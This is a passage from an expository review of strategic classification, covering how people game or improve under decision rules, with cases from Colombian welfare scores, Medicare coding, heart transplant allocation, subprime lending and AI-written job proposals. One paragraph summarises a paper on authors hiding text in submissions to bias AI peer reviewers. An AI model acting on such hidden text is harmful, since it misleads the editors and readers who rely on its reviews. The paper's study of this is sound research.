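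Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. Let s be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule. Let k be the least curvature of the error as the rule changes, and K the fastest rate at which its slope can change when the rule or the data change. Retraining converges on a single stable point if

s < k / K

Roughly, people must respond weakly enough that each correction is smaller than the last. The condition does not cover a lender that just counts wrong decisions, because that count changes in whole steps and has no curvature.

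### Whether people respond as the model predicts

Standard strategic classification assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, which gives a testable prediction. With a threshold of 60, every applicant with a true score between 50 and 60 would report exactly 60, so the lender would see a spike at 60 and nobody just below it.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves that the standard model always produces a jump in the distribution of scores at the cutoff if anyone manipulates, and finds that real scores often lack one. In American credit data from 2003, scores ranged from 300 to 850 and lenders commonly required 620 for their best rates, but the distribution was smooth. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews when they are just below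 a rounding point. Earlier researchers found no significant jump at those points either.

New York's high school exit exams did produce jumps in the score distribution at the pass marks, because the teachers grading them deliberately moved some students just over the line. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading in 2012. These teachers knew the rule exactly and had complete control over the score, as the standard model assumes, but most borrowers and students have neither that knowledge nor that control.

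People can game their scores and still leave a smooth distribution if they aim at slightly different scores or miss their targets. Jagadeesan and colleagues also acknowledge that lenders use different cut-offs and consider other information, which would blur any jump in the credit data. The smooth distribution is therefore stronger evidence against perfect responses to a single threshold than against manipulation in general.

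Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the standard model's stable points can disappear when a randomly chosen share of people, however small, does not respond strategically. Suppose that 10% of applicants never manipulate their data. With a threshold of 60, the lender sees a few applicants with scores between 50 and 60, all of them honest and qualified. Retraining therefore lowers the threshold to 50, which lets in people who start at 40 and manipulate their scores. The lender raises the threshold again in small steps, but at about 54.7 retraining returns it to 50, and the cycle repeats.

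In the *noisy response* model, each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. An applicant might pay to raise their score to 58 when the threshold is 60, and waste the money. Because these errors differ from person to person, the overall response is smooth, and stable points still exist when some people don't manipulate their data. The best threshold is also less strict than under the standard model, so qualified people bear a smaller burden.

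*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers errors that follow a pattern. It draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices. According to the theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overweight small probabilities. The paper distinguishes two ways a rule designed for rational people can fail when people choose this way.

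*Over-defence* means guarding against manipulation that doesn't happen. If each cost feels twice as large to applicants as it really is, they will raise their scores by only five points, and a threshold of 60 will reject qualified people with true scores between 50 and 55. *Under-defence* is the opposite error. If fear of rejection makes a loan feel worth 1.5, applicants will raise their scores by up to 15 points, and unqualified people with true scores as low as 45 will be approved.

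Lv and colleagues prove that accuracy falls in both cases if enough people deviate by a large enough amount. Relying on the rational model is therefore risky, but a lender can't tell from this result how to correct the model. The paper uses loss aversion to explain both failures, since it can make people give up because the effort or expense seems too great, or do too much because they dread rejection. So a lender would have to measure how its own applicants behave. The paper's opening examples concern investors and disease screening as well as credit, and people may behave differently when they apply for a loan.

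People may also not know the rule. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who know only that the decision-maker uses one of several fairness requirements. They try a change, see the decision and update their beliefs before trying again. Milli and colleagues give a real example of gradual learning, in which self-published romance authors used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could start with the threshold that ignores gaming and raise it slowly as people learn. This would spare the earliest qualified applicants the burden of meeting a threshold designed for gaming that hasn't started yet.

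Applicants can also learn by copying someone who succeeded, if they know anyone who did. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), Lv, Mao and colleagues model people who imitate accepted applicants similar to themselves. Their behavior depends on whom they can see as well as on the decision rule, which the standard model can't represent. Suppose an applicant with a true score of 52 knows only one successful borrower, who has a score of 65. She may conclude that she needs 13 more points, at a cost of 1.3, and give up, although eight points would have been enough.

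## The difference between gaming and improvement

An applicant who needs a few more points on a phone-based credit score could get them by phoning friends every evening or by finding steadier work. The basic model of strategic classification treats both as gaming, but steadier work would probably make her a better borrower. A lender that blocked every response to its rule would prevent the pointless calls but also lose this benefit.

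### Defining gaming by cause or by desert

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two by their effects. An action is improvement if it makes the target better, and gaming if it changes only the signal. To judge a whole decision rule, f, they compare the average target, Y, before and after people respond to it:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

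A rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, it can be above zero even if most people game the rule, as long as a few improve enough.

One example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule will produce better engineers if contributing teaches people to write better software, but only more contributions if good engineers just happen to contribute more. The company's past data might look the same in either case.

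A normative definition depends instead on what people deserve. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) define gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that brings people "unwarranted positive outcomes", so that someone who should have been refused is approved. When someone who deserves approval would otherwise be refused, changing only the signal to get approved is *error correction*.

The causal and normative definitions of gaming conflict when a lender raises its threshold from 50 to 60 to allow for inflated scores. A qualified applicant with a true score of 55 then has to inflate her score by five points to get a loan. This is gaming under the causal definition, because her creditworthiness stays the same, but not under the normative one, because she deserves the loan.

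### Three hard cases

Preparing for an exam can be either gaming or improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, quote a list of seven kinds of test preparation from Daniel Koretz, who writes about educational testing. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is at the other extreme, with reallocation, alignment and coaching in between.

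Suppose the target is a student's knowledge of mathematics, and her tutor notices that the exam always has ten questions on fractions. If they spend the whole month on fractions, she learns some mathematics but misses the geometry she would otherwise have studied, so her overall knowledge may rise or fall. If the tutor instead teaches her to spot unlikely answers in multiple-choice questions, her score rises but her knowledge doesn't, which is gaming on the causal definition. Teaching her this may still be error correction if she knows the mathematics and would have failed only because the format was new to her.

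Credit card balances raise a similar problem. Suppose a bank reports each customer's balance to a credit bureau on the last day of the month, and a high balance lowers the credit score. One customer charges $900 every month and always pays it off a week after the report. If she starts paying two days before the report, the bureau sees a balance near zero. Her income and spending are the same, so she is gaming on the causal definition. But she may also be correcting an error, because the old reported balance made a reliable customer look short of money. Another customer, who is a bad risk, is gaming on both definitions if he borrows from his brother to clear the card before the report and runs the balance up again the next day to repay him.

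Neither customer has changed how much they owe for more than a few days. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, contrast gaming with the behaviour of a borrower who starts paying her debts on time because she has learned that this raises her score. Her motive is strategic, but she has probably become more creditworthy.

The definitions conflict most sharply when someone deceives a system to avoid the effects of its mistake. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a woman who would be kept in custody because of a risk assessment tool. The policy is to release anyone who is unlikely to be violent, but the tool predicts rearrest for any offence. She isn't violent, but she has a drug addiction that makes a rearrest for a minor offence likely. If she lies about the addiction, the tool wrongly predicts that she is unlikely to be rearrested, and the court correctly releases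 her. They make a similar argument about people who change their names on job or housing applications to avoid racial or gender bias.

But a violent person can hide an addiction just as easily. If addiction also helps to predict violence, the lie will sometimes lead the court to release someone it should have held. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) expect gaming to increase errors in most cases, though they allow for rare exceptions. The argument that gaming corrects errors is more convincing when a tactic mainly helps people whom the system treats unfairly, as an altered name does.

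The normative definition is better for judging conduct, but people must agree on who deserves what before they can apply it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the system operator's point of view. The causal definition is more useful for designing a rule, because a lender needs to know whether repayment will rise when applicants respond to the rule, whatever their motives.

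### Which behaviour a scoring rule can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan model a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the effort, only the features it produces. If xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, feature i is

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …)

Here αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The evaluator announces how it will score the features, and the person chooses the mix of actions that scores highest.

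In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark, but the teacher can still make it the best choice by giving the two marks similar weight in the final grade. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the final grade, assuming each hour adds as much as the last.

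| Test's share of the grade | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Copying |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Studying |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Cheating |

Studying is the best choice when the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. Replacing an hour of studying without losing points on either mark takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme could get a student to do nothing but study.

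Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. A rule can induce someone to put all their effort into one action exactly when no mix of other actions would produce features at least as good for less effort. A similar condition covers combinations of actions. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the behaviour, a simple weighted sum of the features can too.

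The practical lesson is to add measures that all rise when the work improves, but that cheats have to raise separately. For example, a review website could rank restaurants by both ratings and visitor numbers. Better food improves both, while an owner who cheats has to buy fake reviews and fake visits separately.

However, the evaluator has to know how much each action contributes to each feature, which may vary from person to person. A student whose older brother kept last year's homework can copy faster than her classmates, so weights that lead them to study may lead her to copy. Finding a suitable rule is also harder when features affect one another. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies this case and finds computational difficulties even when people have complete information.

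### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

The teacher in this example already knows that studying increases knowledge and copying doesn't. Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who successfully designs incentives for improvement must have this kind of causal knowledge, even if they never call it causal. People can improve the target only by changing something that causes it, so the designer has to distinguish causes from features that merely correlate with it.

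The proof starts with a hypothetical procedure that, given any target and any set of features, either returns a rule that incentivises improvement or reports that no such rule exists. Suppose we know that either income directly affects savings or savings directly affect income, but not which. We make savings the target and let people change only their income. If the procedure returns a rule, income affects savings. Otherwise, savings affect income.

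Repeating this for every linked pair of variables would reveal the direction of every causal link. Researchers generally can't determine those directions from observational data alone, so a procedure that could must include causal knowledge from somewhere else. The proof assumes that, for every causal link, some change to the cause would improve the effect.

Miller and colleagues add that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", since designers can learn about causes by experiment. The procedure in the proof also has to work for every problem, but a lender has only one problem to solve and might need to learn only a single fact, such as whether budgeting lessons improve repayment. It could find out by offering the lessons to a random half of its customers.

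A rule can incentivise improvement without using causes of the target. For example, a high mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam can still make people study if studying is the easiest way to get a high mark. Miller and colleagues construct a mathematical case in which a rule uses only an effect of the target. People still improve if changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. A designer therefore needs to know how difficult each action is as well as what it causes.

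### The case for using only causes

An advantage of causal features is that when someone changes them, the outcome changes too, so the prediction can remain accurate. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that a model then has to account for both how people change their features in response to the rule and how those changes affect the outcome.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study when a decision rule should use only the causes of the outcome it predicts. They suggest that income may affect loan repayment, while education may predict repayment only because a person's social background influences both.

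Suppose 100 applicants have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100. Half also get family help worth 10 points, which the lender can't see. Applicants repay if their income and help add up to at least 50. At first, everyone with family help has a college certificate and nobody else does, but the certificate has no effect on repayment.

One lender approves applicants with incomes of 50 and above. Another also approves applicants with incomes of 40 and above if they have a certificate. Certificates then become almost free, and each applicant is willing to raise her income by up to 10 points to get a loan.

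| Features the lender uses | Mistakes before anyone responds | Mistakes after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 5 qualified rejected | None |
| Income and certificate | None | 10 unqualified accepted |

The first lender is somewhat less accurate at first because it ignores the certificate, which reveals who has family help. But once people respond to the rule, everyone with an income between 40 and 50 raises it to 50, which is enough for them to repay with or without help. Under the second rule, applicants without help get a certificate instead of earning enough to repay.

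Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A rule based only on causes can reach zero error if hidden factors matter only within a limited range and people are willing to change enough to leave that range. The rule stays accurate if people later become willing to change even more. In their simulations, the best rule gives less weight to the non-causal feature as people become more willing to adapt, and eventually ignores it.

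If hidden factors matter at every income level, some error is unavoidable. A causal rule loses the information in the features it ignores, but this loss has a limit. A rule that uses every feature keeps more information but relies on patterns that people can break, and Góis and colleagues prove that the resulting error has no upper limit. This is partly because their measure of error penalises a confident wrong prediction without limit, whereas the share of wrong decisions can't exceed 100%. The result also describes a worst case. If certificates were hard to get, the lender would lose information by ignoring them and gain little protection.

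Basing decisions on causes of the outcome doesn't prevent fraud. Income may affect repayment, but the number an applicant types on a form doesn't, so the lender still has to verify the reported income.

Applicants may also benefit from such a rule. Góis and colleagues find that when an institution starts to anticipate people's responses, people lose in the short term because fewer of them get approved. In the long term they can gain on average, if getting approved for something they can't manage, such as a home loan, harms them enough. The gain isn't shared equally. An applicant with an income of 45 and family help would have repaid anyway, but she still has to earn five more points.

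### When nobody can sort the features

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people who change their features become as likely to succeed as those who had the same features all along, rather than dividing features into causes and non-causes. Under this assumption, with only one feature, the best threshold lies between the one that ignores these changes and the one that treats them all as gaming.

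In the earlier lending example, these two thresholds were 50 and 60. If every added point made an applicant more creditworthy, neither threshold would cause mistakes. But the lower one would produce ten more good borrowers per 100 applicants, because people who started between 40 and 50 would have a reason to improve.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested a method based on this assumption on four real datasets and one artificial one. On home-equity credit data, it was wrong in 22.0% of cases, compared with 32.5% for a method that treats all responses as gaming and 38.9% for a standard method. It had the lowest error on four of the five datasets. But the researchers simulated people's responses using the same assumption, so these results can't show whether real borrowers would improve. The assumption clearly fails for the phone score, which applicants can raise without becoming more reliable.

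They also prove that, under their assumptions, the rule designed for gaming makes no more mistakes on average than the rule that ignores responses. This also holds if every response is gaming, since the rule is designed for that case. The rule designed for gaming is therefore a sensible default for a lender that cares only about accuracy and doesn't know how responses affect repayment, although its stricter threshold still leaves qualified applicants worse off.

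### Screening in several stages

If gaming a single test takes less effort than improving, people who care only about passing will game it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows how a series of tests can change this. In its model, people move up or down a ladder of levels, and higher levels have harder tests and larger rewards. A test can also leave someone at their current level if the result is too uncertain. Skills fade between tests, but some of each improvement carries over, while the effects of gaming do not.

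In one simulation, a point of improvement costs 0.80, a point of gaming costs 0.75, and people keep 90% of their skill from one round to the next. Someone with no skill who wants to show a score of 3 in every round has to fake all 3 points each time, at a cost of 2.25. If she has already built her skill up to 3, it falls to 2.7 between rounds, so she needs only 0.3 points of improvement, at a cost of 0.24.

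The difficulty is getting people to build up the skill. Huang and colleagues prove that if the steps between levels are small enough, people who never game can end up better off in the long run than people who never improve, because each round takes little effort. This can fail if gaming takes far less effort than improvement or the rewards are very large. Fading skills also limit how high the levels can go, because people with more skill lose more of it each round.

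When people mostly game a test, a little improvement can leave the decision-maker worse off. In the simulations, people who only occasionally improved reached more levels where they could then cheat, and the tests became less accurate.

The theorem compares two fixed habits, so it doesn't show that people will choose the better one. In the model, anyone who thinks only about the next test still games it, because gaming takes less effort than improving. Huang and colleagues used a learning algorithm to find the best long-term strategy, which sometimes favoured improvement, especially when the steps were small. A job ladder that people climb over many years may therefore encourage improvement more than a one-off loan application.

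### When manipulation carries information

An action can leave the target unchanged and still help the decision-maker. The economist Michael Spence analysed this in his work on job-market signalling. Suppose a qualification teaches nothing useful, and earning it takes 3 units of effort for able workers and 6 for other workers. If a job is worth 5 units of effort to everyone and goes only to people with the qualification, only able workers will earn the qualification. The employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly, although the qualification hasn't made anyone better at the job.

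This works only because the qualification costs some workers more than others. If it cost everyone 4, all the workers would get it, and if it cost everyone 6, none would. As Cofone and Strandburg point out, an employee's promise to work hard after a promotion takes no effort, so it is weak evidence. Working hard for several weeks beforehand is better evidence, though the employee could still slack off after the promotion.

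Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Ten hours of volunteering is weak evidence of devotion, because people volunteer briefly for many reasons. Five years at ten hours a week is much stronger evidence, since few people without that devotion would keep it up just to get the job.

Getting the useless qualification in Spence's model is gaming under the causal definition but not under the normative one, because nobody gets a job they don't deserve. It is still wasteful, as able workers spend 3 each to prove an ability they already had. A test that measured ability directly at a lower cost would be better for everyone.

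In Spence's case, the better candidates send the signal, but manipulation can also be informative when only the worse candidates attempt it. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) models academic journals whose referees can either read a paper themselves or give it to an AI system. Authors can hide text in their papers that biases the AI system's review. If AI reviews are cheap but poor, referees may delegate every paper to the AI system, and peer review collapses.

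If the chance of detection is moderate, only researchers with low-quality papers risk manipulating them. A manipulated paper that is caught is therefore probably poor, which gives referees a reason to read some papers themselves. Gans shows that this can keep peer review going and leave authors and referees better off overall than if manipulation were impossible.

Manipulation no longer helps once AI reviews are of intermediate or high quality. Strong detection is then the best policy, because it lets journals rely on AI reviews alone. Even when manipulation does help, it does so by making referees less willing to delegate to a tool too poor to trust with the decision.

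## Documented gaming in benefits, health care, credit and hiring

Researchers studying a real system usually see only the recorded score, not the true one, so they need other evidence that somebody changed it. In Colombia, that evidence was a sudden drop in the number of people scoring just above the limit for welfare benefits.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia's government began selecting people for welfare programmes with a score that ran from 0, the poorest, to 100. Interviewers went door to door with a questionnaire on housing, utilities, education, work and family size, and a computer program added up fixed points for the answers. For example, a cement floor added 3.70 points, while a dirt floor added none. The most common limit in urban areas was 47, and people who scored at or below it could get subsidised health insurance. The calculation was automatic, but people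 collected the answers and each municipality processed its own data.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of the population, from 1994 to 2003. Until 1997, about as many people scored just above the eligibility limit of 47 as just below it. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below the limit than just above it. The estimated gap, where zero means no gap, rose from 0.02 in 1997 to 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001.

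Economists call this pile-up *bunching*. To test for it, a researcher counts the people at each score, fits one curve to the counts below the limit and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the curves at the limit. Living conditions vary gradually across a population, so there is no natural reason for many more people to score 47 than 48. A large gap suggests that somebody knew the limit and could put scores on the favorable side of it.

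A bunching test can't identify who manipulated their scores, and it misses manipulation that lands far from the limit. Camacho and Conover therefore looked for families in the same municipality and month whose scores matched on all four parts of the formula. In the places where this happened most, they found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. 97% of them scored below the limit of 47, compared with about half the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with the same supervisor and the same person entering the data. They all scored 31, which is too far below the limit for a bunching test to detect.

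When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the original scores. Whoever manipulated the system had mostly changed the answers and left the program to calculate the scores. Checking the program's arithmetic would therefore have found little wrong.

Several innocent explanations don't fit the data. The formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers produce no jump at 47. Colombia's 1999 recession doesn't explain the jump either, because household surveys from 1997 and 2003, which didn't affect anyone's benefits, give a smooth distribution when scored with the same formula. If municipalities had left their poorest neighbourhoods until last, the whole distribution would have shifted instead of being cut off at 47, and the mix of neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant. Some families probably lied or hid possessions, but that alone wouldn't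 explain why the gap appeared just after officials learned the formula.

The evidence linking the gap to local politics is suggestive, but the main result rests on only 132 observations. In the six months before a mayoral election, the gap was about 0.18 standard deviations larger where the previous election had been one standard deviation more competitive. There was no such link in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier. Before officials had the formula, some seem to have courted voters by holding more interviews around elections. Many people still believed then that an interview was enough to qualify.

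Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, about a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. Whether this did harm depends on who those people were. If the formula had wrongly excluded families in need, lowering their scores would count as error correction under Cofone and Strandburg's definition. If officials favoured their supporters, money went to those supporters instead of to poorer people. It is not possible to tell from the records which was more common.

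Bunching also undermines a standard method of evaluating benefits, in which researchers compare people just below a limit with people just above it and assume the two groups are otherwise alike. In Colombia after 1997, many people were just below the limit because someone had manipulated their scores.

The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating that version too.

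### Diagnoses that raise payments to insurers

In Medicare Advantage in the United States, each additional diagnosis can bring in more money, so there is no single cutoff for scores to bunch at, as there was in Colombia.

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for older people. More than half of those eligible now choose a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer covers their care for a fixed payment per person. To stop insurers losing money on sick members, Medicare uses an automatic formula to adjust the payment by a *risk score*. A statistical model calculates this score largely from each member's recorded diagnoses, which doctors and insurers supply.

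Insurers can gain by recording more diagnoses even if every diagnosis is true. Medicare bases its payment for a diagnosis on what patients with that diagnosis cost in the traditional programme, where doctors have less reason to list every condition. Suppose doctors there record depression only when it is severe, and these patients cost an extra $3,000 a year. An insurer that screens all its members and also records mild cases will receive the same $3,000 for mildly depressed members who cost only an extra $500.

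In the newest official estimate, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress, projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on them in the traditional programme. Coding accounts for only $22 billion. Another $57 billion comes from *favourable selection*, the tendency of plans to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. The two sums exceed the total because, without them, the plans would have been about $3 billion cheaper than traditional Medicare.

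MedPAC attributes the $22 billion to causes that range from more thorough record-keeping to fraud, and says that the available data often can't separate them, so the figure is not an estimate of cheating. It makes the estimate by comparing plan members' risk scores with those of similar people in traditional Medicare. For 2026 it projects that the members' scores will be about 10% higher. Medicare then cuts all plans' scores by 5.9%, the minimum that the law requires, which leaves them about 4% too high.

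The uniform cut takes 5.9% from a plan that codes no more heavily than traditional doctors, while a plan that codes very heavily still comes out ahead. Similarly, a lender that raises its threshold because some applicants inflate their scores penalises the applicants who don't. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, and eight organisations coded more than 20% above the traditional level. Heavy coders can spend the extra money on better benefits and draw members away from other plans.

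Changing the model has helped more. Between 2024 and 2026, Medicare phased in a new version designed to make payments less sensitive to coding differences, and MedPAC estimates that it reduced the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each year. MedPAC had projected a year earlier that excess spending would be 20% for 2025, and it cites the new model as a main reason its later figure is lower.

The size of the coding gap is in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that puts the gap at only 1.5% to 2%. If that is the gap after the legal cut, the overpayment from coding would be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion. The industry group has an obvious interest in a low number, but the agency's leaders have less of one, so the $22 billion figure is best treated as one serious estimate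 among others.

Most of the people who pay for this don't know it. MedPAC calculates that the full $76 billion adds about $175 a year to each person's Medicare premium. People in the traditional programme pay it too, although they receive none of the plans' extra benefits.

### Heart pumps and the transplant list

In heart transplant allocation, a patient's medical treatment serves as a signal of urgency. Until October 2018, American hospitals sorted patients waiting for a heart into three tiers, but most were in the top tier, so the system did little to identify the most urgent cases. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* describes the new system, which gives much more weight to the device that keeps a patient alive. Patients gained priority if they were on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, or had a balloon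 pump, a temporary device in the main artery that helps the heart. Stable patients who could live at home with a longer-lasting implanted pump lost priority.

The use of a temporary heart device was a reasonable proxy for how urgently a patient needed a transplant, because doctors mostly kept these devices for very sick patients. But the new rule assigns a fixed rank based on a treatment that the patient's own doctors choose. A doctor who thinks a patient could manage on drugs now has a reason to insert a balloon pump, since it would move the patient up the list.

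The use of balloon pumps to support patients until a transplant rose by more than 300%, according to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*. This is not conclusive evidence of gaming, because the policy was meant to send more hearts to patients on these devices. Their share of transplants would have risen even if doctors had not changed any treatments. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* adds that better technology may have kept very sick patients alive long enough to receive a heart.

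Stronger evidence comes from patients with certain rarer conditions, namely unusually stiff or thick heart muscle or a heart defect present from birth. Balloon pumps and similar devices generally don't help these patients, so the new rules let doctors request an exception instead. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* reports that most of them joined the list in the fourth tier but tended to be in the second by the time of transplant. They appear to have moved up through balloon pumps rather than exceptions. Some may have become sicker and needed emergency support, but that doesn't easily explain why so many would need a device that usually does little for their condition.

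Survival figures for heart transplant patients are consistent with gaming but don't prove it. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* reports that 1,000-day survival among patients who were on ECMO at transplant rose from 71% in the earlier period to 81% in the later one. Survival among other patients fell slightly, from 86% to 84%. The ECMO group would have done better if doctors had started putting healthier patients on ECMO, but also if doctors had become more skilled with the machine, or if patients had spent less time on it because they received a heart sooner.

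The policy may still have been an improvement. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that, among high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO, fewer died or deteriorated while waiting and about as many survived for three years after a transplant. Some patients are worse off, including those with implanted pumps, who now receive transplants at lower rates according to *Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival*. A patient who has a device inserted only to move up the list also takes on the risks of an invasive procedure. If every hospital inserted devices for this reason, the order of the list would stay much the same, but more patients would be on pumps.

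### The information that lenders stopped collecting

A proxy can also fail when nobody manipulates it. As in the earlier example of applicants without payslips, a model fitted to loans that officers approved after an interview will predict too few defaults once the interviews stop, because the people who get loans at each credit score will then be riskier.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that American lenders had little reason to pay loan officers to talk to subprime mortgage borrowers, who have weak credit, if they planned to sell the loans to investors. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer had learned in conversation. The share of subprime loans sold to investors grew from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

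Lenders left no record of the information they stopped collecting, so Rajan and colleagues had to infer the change from interest rates. In 1997, the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006, they explained almost 50%. Lenders seem to have shifted from considering many factors when setting rates to relying heavily on the two numbers that investors could check.

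The researchers then fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000, similar in approach to one the rating agency Standard & Poor's used, and applied it to later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, but the model predicted only about 6%. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for those who supplied few documents, the cases in which an interview should matter most.

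Falling house prices, the obvious rival explanation, can't account for the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, because national prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year, then made a second version that also used the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows how many percentage points of defaults each version missed.

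| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997 to 2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted each year, with later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

House prices therefore explain about half of the refitted model's error. Refitting alone reduces the error but does not eliminate it, because each year's lending differs from the earlier records used to fit the model.

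Two other explanations for the model's errors fit the evidence poorly. If borrowers had inflated their own credit scores, many scores should have dropped soon after the loan, especially among borrowers with low scores, where the model did worst. In a separate set of loans, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores. If cheaper funding had led lenders to knowingly accept riskier people, interest rates for people with the same score should have spread out as lenders charged the riskier ones more, but the rates moved closer together. In a further check, a model based on the earliest loans predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in loan sales, with an average error close to zero.

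The evidence of what loan officers did is indirect, but the pattern is specific enough that it would be difficult to produce by accident. The lenders exploited the gap between what investors could measure and what investors wanted to know. This isn't gaming in the strict sense, since the lenders didn't alter a signal. In the version published in 2015, Rajan, Seru and Vig make the slightly stronger claim that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported figures even when unreported facts suggested a worse borrower.

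Standard & Poor's corrected its model in November 2007, raising predicted defaults by about 60% for loans without documents, which investors had already bought.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A cover letter tailored to a job may once have identified able workers, as the qualification does in Spence's model, because they could write one with less effort. Generative AI can now produce such a letter for anyone in seconds.

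Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly in the middle of that period, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com added its own AI proposal-writing tool.

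The researchers had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted its job, using nine questions such as whether the writer had clearly read the details of the post. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer scored zero on the questions about tailoring. In a small test, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other. The average score rose from 5.2 out of 18 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the last months of the data. Proposals written with the website's tool averaged 11.9.

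Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. By 2024, the equivalent price cut had fallen to $15. Employers had good reason to give proposals less weight. In the earlier period, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and hired freelancers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the proposal no longer predicted the rating. The later sample is much smaller, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

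The time freelancers spent on an application still predicted good work. Employers can't see that time, though, and once freelancers used AI, the text no longer reflected it. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took less time scored higher.

Individual freelancers' scores also rose, most sharply when the tool arrived, so a change in who used the website can't explain the increase. AI may have changed the jobs themselves or how well freelancers did them, which is harder to rule out. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written proposals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation removed the signal completely, whereas in the real market a good proposal still had some value.

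Employers on the website chose freelancers by hand, and the ranking they saw ignored the text of proposals. The study therefore provides evidence about proposal text as a signal, but it doesn't test an automated rule. Software that scored the same proposals would still have had the same problem, because the text had stopped predicting good work.

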